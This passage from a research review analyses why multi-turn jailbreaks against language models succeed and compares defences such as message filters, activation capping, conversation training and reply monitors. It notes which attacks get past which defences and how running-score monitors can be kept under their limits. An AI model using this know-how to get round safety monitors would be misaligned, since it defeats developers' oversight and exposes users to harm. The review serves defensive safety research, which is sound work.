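The objection about coherence applies less to the inserted refusals, since a refusal can come at any point in a conversation. Their stronger effect near the end matches the success of the single final refusal that Chen and colleagues used as a defence, and it too may only mean that recent text has more influence. The result for the opening passage is harder to interpret because the researchers both removed the scene-setting text and added a more firmly worded refusal than those they inserted elsewhere.

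Keeping two passages also worked less well than keeping one, which is odd if every compliant passage moves the model further from refusal. The paper suggests that middle passages act as noise once the opening is gone.

### How much history a successful attack needs

STAR also tested its attack on Llama-3-8B with no accumulated history, so that every turn was a separate query. The failure rate, the share of target requests that ended in full compliance, fell by a reported 25.5%. This probably means percentage points, because the accompanying plot shows differences between failure rates. The full attack had a failure rate of 94.0% on the same model and test set, so the rate without history would be 68.5%, or 70.0% if the reduction is relative.

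On either reading, the attack without history worked nearly three-quarters as often as the full one, which suggests that most of the full attack's success came from wording and repeated tries. The paper nevertheless describes the failures as fundamentally dependent on accumulation across turns, because removing history had a larger effect than removing any other component.

Another of these experiments removed the retries, which lowered the rate by 19.7 points. Removing them also meant that refusals stayed in the conversation history, so the drop could come from the refusals, the loss of extra tries, or both.

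Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of a successful conversation was still necessary once the attacker had found it. They dropped the earliest user messages, ran the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. Let $v_j$ be the judge's score at turn $j$ of the original conversation, and $\tilde v_{j,k}$ the score after running only the last $k$ of those $j$ messages. The effective horizon is

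$$H = \min\{k : \tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest loss of score they allowed. If the last two of five messages reach the original score and the last one alone doesn't, the effective horizon is 2.

The experiments tested two attack methods, each on a different Llama model, with conversations of up to five turns. Successful conversations of three or more turns needed about 50–60% of their messages on average. In a larger sample of 111 successful five-turn conversations, the average was 51%. For successful two-turn conversations, it was 73% with one method and 68% with the other. Since a two-turn conversation needs either one or both of its messages, these averages imply that the final message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases, respectively.

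In those cases, the earlier messages can't have been necessary for moving the model out of a refusal basin. As Wei and colleagues point out, they could still have helped the attacker search for the final message, which is close to the explanation that these attacks succeed through repeated tries. The other conversations did seem to need some earlier messages.

The method probably underestimates horizons. It reruns each conversation once at each possible length, and the effective horizon is the shortest length that works, even if by luck. A conversation that no rerun reproduces has no effective horizon, so the average excludes it. Wei and colleagues say that repeating the reruns could make the estimates more robust.

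These results are compatible with the STAR finding that less history means less compliance. Wei and colleagues looked for any shorter ending that worked, while the STAR experiment measured the effect of particular cuts. Wei and colleagues also let the model write new replies, which would have kept the shortened conversations more coherent.

### An early jump in the activations

The strongest evidence that the change is sudden rather than gradual comes from hidden activations. The STAR researchers measured how far Llama-3-8B's final-layer activations pointed along the refusal direction. The value was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of an attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

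About 94% of the fall came at the first step. If each turn had worn down refusal by a similar amount, the decline would have been more even. The paper therefore describes an early jump across the boundary, followed by small movements on the other side, where the model's own compliant replies keep the conversation. It states that a safety failure doesn't require gradual erosion. This is close to the basin account, except that the conversation can leave refusal without many small steps.

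However, 2.35 and 0.13 belong to different prompts. The first value is for the bare request with no conversation around it, and the second is for a reworded request in a setting that makes it look legitimate. Similarly, if one customer asked the bookshop assistant "Who is the murderer?" and another asked in a separate conversation how novelists conceal culprits, the first question might give the assistant a high value and the second a low one, even though no conversation had moved from one value to the other.

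The measurements therefore fit equally well with a detector that the attack never triggers. Probe results on Crescendo in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* also suggest this, since the activations stayed in a benign region. To observe a jump, a researcher would need to add the same plain request to a copy of the transcript after each turn and measure the activations on that request. A large drop after the first turn would mean that the conversation had changed how the model processes the same request.

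The later values, which stay near zero, don't establish that compliance is stable either. When a reply was too much like a refusal, the researchers replaced it in the history with a harmless substitute. When the score fell, they tried other messages before updating the history. These steps kept out text that would have pulled the model back towards refusing, so even a model with a strong tendency to return to refusal could produce the same values.

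The paper also presents a two-dimensional plot in which the first step is long and the later ones are short. The plot uses t-SNE, a method for displaying high-dimensional data that is designed to keep close neighbours together. t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve longer distances, so a step's length on the plot may not match its length in the activations. The values along the refusal direction don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

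Comparing attacks raises further doubt about whether these values can predict success. Two other attacks, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, kept clearly positive values along the refusal direction and stayed near the boundary on the plot. Yet X-Teaming succeeded on 85.5% of requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and ActorAttack on 79.0%, compared with 89.0% for STAR, so a large difference in activations accompanied a modest difference in success. A threshold could explain this, because any value below it would be low enough for an attack to succeed. But then how far a route went past the threshold would be of little use for ranking it.

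An appendix to the STAR paper gives a Bayesian reading of the results, in which evidence from each turn accumulates until it outweighs the model's prior tendency to refuse. According to the paper, abrupt transitions also fit this reading, since consistent evidence can quickly concentrate belief on one hypothesis. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from one based on basins of attraction.

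### "Basins" on a map of prompts

*Manifold of Failure* reports that "attraction basins" cover 93.9% of the mapped cells for Llama-3-8B, 64.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-5-Mini. These basins are connected regions of the map with scores above 0.5, with no movement between cells. The study also used only single messages, so the percentages don't measure how easily a conversation moves toward compliance.

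The map is a grid of 625 cells. A prompt's position depends on how indirectly the request is worded and how much authority the speaker claims. A search program made 15,000 attempts for each model and kept only the highest-scoring prompt it found in each cell.

The 93.9% figure for Llama-3-8B is based only on the strongest prompt in each cell that the search filled, so it isn't the share of all prompts that worked. The basins cover 59% of the whole grid for Llama-3-8B and 23% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5-Mini's highest score was 0.50, exactly at the cut-off, with every search method tried.

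The paper's claim that its basins "persist" is about whether they survive a defence. The researchers placed three kinds of filter or rewriting program in front of Llama-3-8B and mapped it again. Of the cells that had been in a basin, 76.5%, 70.0% and 27.3% remained in one, depending on the defence. This test doesn't concern conversations either, so it doesn't show whether a model keeps complying once the pressure stops.

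A map like this could still help predict whether a prompt will succeed, because a researcher can work out a new prompt's position before sending it. Testing this would mean checking whether cells with high scores also have high success rates for prompts not used in the search. Extending the map to conversations would require sending the same prompt after different histories, since a prompt's position on the present map depends only on its own text.

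### What four accounts predict

Each of the experiments above fits more than one explanation. The table shows what four explanations predict for routes to the same request, assuming that the messages make sense in any order and don't depend on the model's replies.

| Account | Order of the same steps | Step size | After a successful attack | More turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two basins | Matters near the boundary | Steps below a minimum almost never succeed | The plain request works, and compliance recovers from weak objections | Sharp rise once the steps bring the state near the boundary |
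| Accumulated evidence | Doesn't matter | Only the total counts | The plain request works, but weak objections add up | Help if they add evidence |
| Untriggered detector | Matters if it makes a message look more harmful in context | Steps above a maximum fail | The plain request fails, but mild ones still work | Help by allowing smaller steps |
| Repeated tries | Doesn't matter | Matters only through each message's own chance of success | The plain request fails as often as before | Raise the cumulative rate, but the first-failure rate stays level or falls |

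The "after a successful attack" column separates the accounts best. If the model refuses the plain request right after a successful attack, neither accumulated evidence nor a move into a compliance basin can easily explain the success. The detector account and the reversed basin account, in which conversations start in the compliance basin, both predict this refusal, but only the second predicts that mild messages would then fail too.

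The other columns are less decisive. A model that adds up evidence but weights recent text more heavily would be sensitive to order. Real attacks could also combine the mechanisms. A detector might block large steps while the replies to small ones supply evidence that makes the next step easier. Researchers should therefore compare how accurately each account predicts new results, rather than reject an account for one wrong prediction.

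### A held-out test

The test doesn't need harmful requests. A researcher could train a model to keep a few hundred harmless secrets, such as the endings of invented novels, and proceed as follows:

1. Write several routes to each secret in advance, using messages that make sense in any order. Vary the order, the step size and the number of turns separately.
2. Measure step size by asking judges to rate how close each message comes to the secret when they read it alone.
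3. Run the routes for half of the secrets. Use the results to fit a model of each account, along with a baseline that knows only the subject, the wording of the last message and the number of tries.
4. Publish predictions for the remaining secrets, and include at least one type of route that was absent from the first half.
5. Run the remaining routes many times each, and compare the predictions among routes to the same secret.
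6. At the end of each route, whether it succeeded or failed, copy the transcript and send the plain request. In further copies, add neutral turns or weak objections first, and in others follow the plain request with a mild one.

Fixing the messages in advance prevents the selection that complicates the STAR experiments. Including the failed routes also helps avoid selection, because researchers who study only successful conversations can't tell whether a feature they share is common in failures too.

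The test would need roughly 350 independent attempts per condition to detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% with 80% power. With 50 attempts per condition, that difference is only about one standard error. Repeated attempts at the same secret provide less information than the same number spread over different secrets, because some secrets are easier to extract than others.

An account that beats the baseline only on familiar types of route probably relies on features of the wording. Success on the new type as well would be much stronger evidence that the account describes what changes during a conversation. The result would still need checking on a model's ordinary refusals, because training on a few hundred secrets might produce more brittle refusals than a commercial model's safety training does.

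### Forecasting from an unfinished conversation

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, come close to such a test. Their program, RECAST, reads the conversation so far and estimates when the first unsafe turn will come. If that turn is $d_t$ turns away, RECAST estimates

$$P(d_t = h \mid \text{conversation up to turn } t)$$

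for $h = 1$, 2 and 3, together with the probability that no unsafe turn comes within the next three. It sees only the text of the conversation, without the model's activations.

The researchers built a dataset of 10,000 conversations, half harmful and half harmless. RECAST predicted 88.3% of the safety failures, on average 2.41 turns in advance, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. When they removed the part that represents changes from one turn to the next, it predicted only 80.2%, and the false-alarm rate rose to 19.1%. So changes between turns seem to help predict failures. This doesn't show that the target model's tendency to refuse has changed, because RECAST could be recognising how attackers write.

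Lin and colleagues held two of their four attack families out of the training data, but they report forecasting accuracy by category of harm, not by attack family. For the two unseen families, they report how much RECAST reduced successful attacks, so we can't tell how accurately it predicted the timing of failures.

RECAST's comparison is also easier than ranking routes. It has to distinguish conversations heading for a failure from harmless ones, which may only require recognising that an attack is in progress. Ranking routes requires telling successful attacks from failed attacks on the same request.

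In one of the paper's examples, a harmful conversation and a harmless one discussed the same subject for four turns, and RECAST gave each a risk score of 0.11 or less. At the fifth turn, the harmful conversation changed direction and its score rose to 0.85. The earlier turns contained little that could identify the outcome, so RECAST could not predict it until the conversation changed direction.

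Researchers ranking routes before running them could use all the planned user messages but not the model's replies. They could adapt RECAST to this task by training it only on prewritten messages, including those from failed attacks. Comparing that version with one that also receives the replies would show how much the outcome depends on the planned messages and how much on what the model happens to say.

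## Where a defence can act

A warning that a conversation is heading for an unsafe reply helps only if the developer can act on it. They could block the user's next message, edit the conversation history, adjust the model's activations, train the model differently, or check each reply before the user receives it. Which of these works best depends partly on why gradual attacks succeed.

| What the defence changes | Account that favours it | Reason |
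| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's next message | Untriggered detector | A filter that uses the history can recognise a request that looks innocent alone |
| The accumulated history | Accumulated evidence | Deleting text deletes the evidence in it |
| The activations | Two basins | A limit on the activations can keep the state from crossing the boundary |
| The trained tendency to refuse | Repeated tries | A lower chance of compliance at each turn lowers the cumulative rate |
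| The reply, checked without its history | Untriggered detector | An innocent-looking conversation can't disguise what the reply contains |

These matches between defences and explanations are loose. Deleting the conversation history would also undo a move between basins, because the model keeps no other record of the conversation. A filter that blocks the right message stops an attack regardless of its mechanism. The success of a defence is therefore weak evidence for the explanation it is matched with.

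### Filtering messages with a learned state

In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) present the defence closest to the language of dynamical systems. They borrow the barrier function from robotics, where engineers use it to keep a machine inside a set of safe states.

An off-the-shelf program first turns each message into a vector that represents its meaning. Let $u_k$ be the vector for the user's message at turn $k$ and $z_k$ the vector for the reply. Two small neural networks, $f$ and $g$, then learn a state $x_k$ for the conversation:

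$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad z_k \approx g(x_k, u_k), \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

Training adjusts both networks until $g$ predicts the replies well. The state is therefore a learned summary of the transcript in 768 numbers. It leaves out the model's replies because $f$ receives only the user's messages, so two conversations with the same user messages have the same state even if the model refused in one and complied in the other.

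A third network estimates how a judge would score the coming reply. Its output, $h(x_{k-1}, u_k)$, is the probability of the unsafe score minus the probability of the likeliest safe score. If these are 0.3 and 0.5, $h$ is −0.2, and a negative value counts as safe. The barrier function takes the worst case over the set $U_{k-1}$ of plausible next messages and adds a margin $\eta$:

$$\phi_k(x) = \max_{u \in U_{k-1}} h(x, u) + \eta.$$

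A state is in the safe set if $\phi_k(x) < 0$, meaning that no plausible next message would get an unsafe reply. To keep the conversation there, Hu and colleagues require at every turn that

$$\phi_k(x_{k-1}) < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{u \in U_{k-1}} \phi_{k+1}\bigl(f(x_{k-1}, u)\bigr) < 0.$$

The second inequality covers one message further ahead. It fails if some plausible message would get a harmless reply but leave the conversation in a state where the next message could get an unsafe one.

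Nobody can check every plausible message, so the researchers trained the networks on messages from three attack methods and assumed that these were the worst cases. In use, the filter blocks a message if $h(x_{k-1}, u_k) + \eta \ge 0$. The mathematical guarantee covers the learned model under that assumption, but the real chatbot may behave differently. The safe set is not a basin, because the conversation stays in it only as long as the filter blocks some of the messages.

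The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The attack rows show success rates in per cent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10, and XSTest measures how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Measurement | No filter | Margin of 0 | Margin of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ActorAttack | 42.5 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Crescendo | 45.0 | 36.0 | 18.0 |
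| Opposite-day | 40.5 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| MMLU, % correct | 66.0 | 64.5 | 46.7 |
| MT-Bench | 7.96 | 7.90 | 7.42 |
| XSTest, % refused | 7.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 |

The larger margin halves Crescendo's success rate but lowers the MMLU score by 18 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to the filter blocking general-knowledge questions, which come without context and were absent from its training. More than a quarter of the questions that the model would otherwise have answered correctly must have scored within 0.001 of the limit. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the filter blocked a message that scored 0.0002 after letting through two that scored about −0.001. Because acceptable and unacceptable messages can score so close together, a tiny change in the margin has large effects.

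The filter needs only text, so it also works with commercial models. Although it was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it lowered Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o from 56.5% to 26.0%. GPT-4o's MT-Bench score fell from 9.35 to 8.77.

The filter did less well in an outside test by Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), whose paper *TRACE* compared it with their own defence on Llama-3.1-8B. The filter reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 50.6%. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.5%, but Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 60.0%, and Chain of Attack's from 98.3% to 87.4%. Researchers may put less effort into tuning a competitor's method than their own, but the uneven results suggest that the filter learned to recognise particular styles of attack. With Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier adapted to multi-turn conversations,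 the average success rate was 55.1%, so giving a classifier the conversation history evidently doesn't ensure that it uses it well.

### Changing the history

In Shnaidman's experiment on factual answers, deleting the conversation history was the most reliable way to undo its effects, and a neutral summary usually worked too. But deletion would force a user who has spent thirty turns debugging a program to explain everything again. A summary preserves the subject, but it may also preserve the attacker's framing if it states the user's account of the conversation's purpose as fact.

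Adding text is less disruptive. The strong effect of late refusals, both on many-shot prompts and in the STAR experiments, suggests adding a safety reminder just before the reply. Changing the history does not protect against repeated attempts in fresh conversations, because they have no earlier turns.

### The Assistant Axis

A developer can change the activations that the model computes from the text, rather than the text itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in these activations that measures how far a model has departed from its usual character as a helpful assistant. They studied Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

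The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and collected 1,200 replies per character. A judge model identified the replies in which the model fully took on the part. The researchers averaged the activations over those replies for each character, and did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference

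$$v = \mu_{\text{assistant}} - \mu_{\text{characters}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{characters}}$ is the mean over all the characters. It closely resembles the direction along which the characters differ most from one another, which has roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical figures at the other.

Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns to find out which kinds of conversation move a model along this axis. The model stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing. It moved much further away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, although none of these were jailbreak attempts. This was true of all three models.

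The drift may come from the messages rather than from an effect that builds up over the conversation. The meaning of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position during its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before, but their regressions didn't include the previous position as a predictor. Adding it would show how much of the model's position carries over after accounting for the message.

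They also describe one conversation as showing an "Assistant attractor". The user gave Qwen a criminal persona, which moved its activations far from the Assistant end. After enough ordinary requests for explanations, the activations returned to their normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones.

The requests for explanations may have pushed the model back toward the Assistant end, since practical questions of this kind were among the messages that kept it there in the other conversations. Its return therefore may not show a restoring force, though it looks like one. If the model had been in a stable compliance basin, where it would keep complying after the pressure ended, it should have been harder to bring back, so the case is weak evidence against such a basin, at least for this persona.

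### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to build a defence that sets a minimum on the model's position. At each token, it replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min\bigl(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\bigr),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of $h$ on the axis, $\tau$ is the minimum, and $v$ has length one. If $\tau = 3$ and the projection is 1, the formula adds $2v$ and raises the projection to exactly 3. If the projection is already 5, nothing changes. The paper calls the method activation capping, although it sets a floor.

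The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their original collection of replies, a value they say is close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies. A floor that high probably changes many ordinary replies slightly as well as correcting extreme ones. They applied the floor at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 single-prompt jailbreaks that give the model a harmful persona. Performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Without a defence, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time, so after a 60% reduction they would still work roughly 26–35% of the time. The figures may be somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of many combinations of layer and threshold, chosen by performance on these same tests.

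The researchers then replayed the user messages from several long conversations. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing delusions about having awakened it. With capping, it gave measured answers and suggested healthier behaviour.

In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, enough examples overcome any fixed amount of steering, but a floor could in principle limit the log odds of compliance themselves. If it kept them at −3 or below, the chance of compliance would never exceed 5%, however long the prompt. This would hold only if all the evidence affected the reply through that one direction. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which applies barrier functions to hidden activations, gives a reason to doubt that condition, since replacing its curved safety boundaries with flat ones more than tripled the rate of harmful replies.

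Capping also only addresses attacks that move the model away from its usual character. The bookshop customer asks literary questions, and the assistant gives away the ending while remaining as helpful and professional as ever. The projection could stay above the floor throughout that conversation, so capping would never take effect. Lu and colleagues didn't test Crescendo or similar attacks, so the size of this limitation is unknown.

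### English thresholds in other languages

The threshold is also specific to the language it was measured in. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, where 1 means identical directions. Two separate English extractions had a similarity of 0.969, so measurement noise doesn't explain the gap.

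The model's normal state was above the English floor only in English. In the other 30 languages, the floor would raise the average activation even when the model was behaving normally, generally by more in languages with less text on the web. A setting that leaves a typical English reply unchanged would therefore alter typical replies in every other language tested.

These results measure position, so they don't establish how well a capped model would behave in Swahili. Steering experiments in nine languages suggest that the axis transfers better than the threshold. Strong steering towards the Assistant end reduced harmful replies from 51.1% to 22.9%, and the English axis did about as well as each language's own. A developer might be able to keep one axis and set a separate threshold for each language. Yoo and colleagues used machine translation without human checks, which could have affected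 the rarer languages most.

### Training on whole conversations

If models fail in long conversations because developers trained them mostly on single requests, training on whole conversations should help. For TRACE, Miah and colleagues collected 4,000 attack conversations from five attack methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations, and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write a short assessment before each reply, listing signs of manipulation, scoring an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the user's intent, and rating the overall risk. The model then answers fully, answers within limits, or declines.

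The average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, and Crescendo's fell from 74.2% to 14.2%. Foot-in-the-door's fell from 80.8% to 20.0%, even though the training data didn't include that attack. The same training reduced the average for Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

The training data alone may not explain the gain. Two earlier defences also trained on multi-turn attacks, but without a written assessment. Attacks against them still had average success rates of 44.4% and 37.5%. These defences also used different conversations and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assessment.

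The trained model still complied fully with about 93% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the same share as before training, but those requests were single prompts. TRACE flagged almost no turns in ordinary long conversations. Neither result covers long, harmless conversations about poisons or computer security, which are a harder case.

In attack conversations, TRACE fully answered 97% of first turns and declined 76% of seventh turns. A detector that uses the conversation history should behave this way, but this doesn't establish what training changed inside the model.

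After training, the attack success rate still rose with repeated tries. A program that made separate single-message attempts succeeded on 11.7% of target requests within three tries and 38.3% within ten. The second figure is close to the 34% or so that the first would imply if every try had the same independent chance of success. The undefended model's figures were 67.5% and 90.8%, so training greatly reduced the chance of success per try.

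Work on models that process images suggests the same. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that training these models on dialogues of one to ten turns made them safer and more helpful in multi-turn conversations, kept their single-turn performance strong, and kept them safe for longer.

### Checking a reply while the model writes it

An output check can stop an attack regardless of which explanation of the attack is correct. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of being unsafe and the check independently catches nine out of ten unsafe replies. Over 51 replies, the chance that at least one unsafe reply gets through is then 23%, compared with 93% without the check.

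The check can also ignore the conversation's framing, which made the probes in the Crescendo experiments classify harmful replies as more benign. A checker that receives only the reply avoids that influence but loses legitimate context. It might stop the bookshop assistant from discussing an ending with a customer who has already finished the novel. It would also have difficulty assessing a reply such as "yes, the second one", which can't be understood without the question.

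Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, check the reply before it is complete. They first fit the activations for 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions to two bell-shaped distributions. At each new token, their program measures the distance from the current activation to the centre of each distribution, allowing for how widely each is spread. The risk is

$$r_t = d_{\text{benign}} - d_{\text{malicious}},$$

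which is positive when the activation is closer to the malicious group. The program smooths the risk over eight tokens, averages it across eight layers to get $\bar r_t$, and updates a running average:

$$p_t = \alpha\,\bar r_t + (1 - \alpha)\,p_{t-1}.$$

An alarm is triggered when $p_t$ stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row. The program then pauses the reply, and a judge, by default the target model itself, classifies the text so far as harmful or not. If the judge labels it harmful, the program ends the reply. Otherwise, the program resets the running score and lets the model continue.

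The activations for disguised prompts often started among those for benign prompts, but moved towards the malicious group as the model wrote its answer. Across 12 attacks on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, TrajGuard stopped about 95% of attempts. It usually intervened within 18 to 33 tokens and added 5.2 milliseconds per token.

The judge prevents many of the false alarms that the activation monitor would raise alone. On harmless prompts to one model, Vicuna-7B, the monitor alone added 18.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, while the monitor and judge together added 1.0. The monitor called the judge an average of 0.06 times per ordinary request and 0.47 times per harmless request that sounded dangerous. A request's activations can therefore fall near the malicious group just because its subject is sensitive.

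Of the 12 attacks, only ActorAttack spreads its aim over several turns. TrajGuard reduced its success rate from 68–85% to 5–14%, depending on the model. This is encouraging, but a long history might cause errors in TrajGuard's monitor, as it seems to have done in the Crescendo probes, because both rely on activations. Liu and colleagues note that the method also needs recalibration for specialised subjects, and outsiders can't use it on commercial models because they can't access the activations.

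### When a monitor should step in

TrajGuard's running average works within a single reply, but the same idea applies to a whole conversation. Suppose a classifier scores four messages at 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. A filter with a limit of 0.5 per message lets them all through. A monitor could instead keep 80% of its previous score and add each new one:

$$S_t = 0.8\,S_{t-1} + s_t.$$

The running score rises from 0.20 to 0.46, 0.72 and then 0.97, passing a limit of 0.8 at turn 4. But a harmless conversation that scores 0.2 on every turn has a running score of $1 - 0.8^t$ after $t$ turns. This reaches 0.79 at turn 7 and 0.83 at turn 8, so the monitor raises a false alarm because the conversation is long.

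Raising the limit to 1 would prevent that alarm, since the harmless score approaches 1 without reaching it. But the attack would then go undetected at turn 4, and an alarm at turn 5 would be too late if the fourth reply had already revealed the ending.

Another remedy is to subtract a normal level of 0.2 from each message's score before adding it to the running score. The harmless conversation then stays at zero, while the attack reaches 0.38 at turn 4 and passes a new limit of 0.35. But a novelist working on a poisoning scene, or a pharmacist asking about overdoses, might send messages that each score 0.3, and their running score would pass the new limit at turn 6. Rising scores alone aren't a reliable sign of an attack either, because ordinary technical conversations also tend to become more specific as they go on.

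A monitor that has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless turn, independently of the others, will flag about 40% of harmless 50-turn conversations. False alarms can also far outnumber real ones because attacks are rare among ordinary users. If the forecasting program RECAST kept its published accuracy on a service where one conversation in a thousand was an attack, it would raise about 139 false alarms for every attack it caught.

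An alarm therefore shouldn't always end the conversation. As in TrajGuard, it could prompt a more careful review, with a reset if the reviewer finds nothing wrong. In the example with a steady score of 0.2 and a limit of 0.8, there would be one review every eight turns instead of an alarm at every turn from the eighth onwards. But if the reviewer is mistaken, the reset would erase evidence of a real attack. Waiting for two high scores in a row would also reduce false alarms, but it would delay the alarm in the attack by at least a turn.

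Intervening early stops the model from writing material that later requests could build on. But the conversation contains the least evidence of harm at that point, so more of the users affected by the intervention will be innocent. Those users lose less from a limited answer, like the middle option in TRACE, than from a refusal.

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) aim to find the earliest turn at which the next reply, together with everything before it, would give the user enough to cause harm. In the bookshop, the assistant could discuss plot devices and even list the suspects, and the monitor would hold back only the reply that let the customer work out the murderer. This spares most harmless conversations, but the monitor has to estimate what the customer can infer, and the transcript may not show that the customer has already read half the novel and needs fewer clues.
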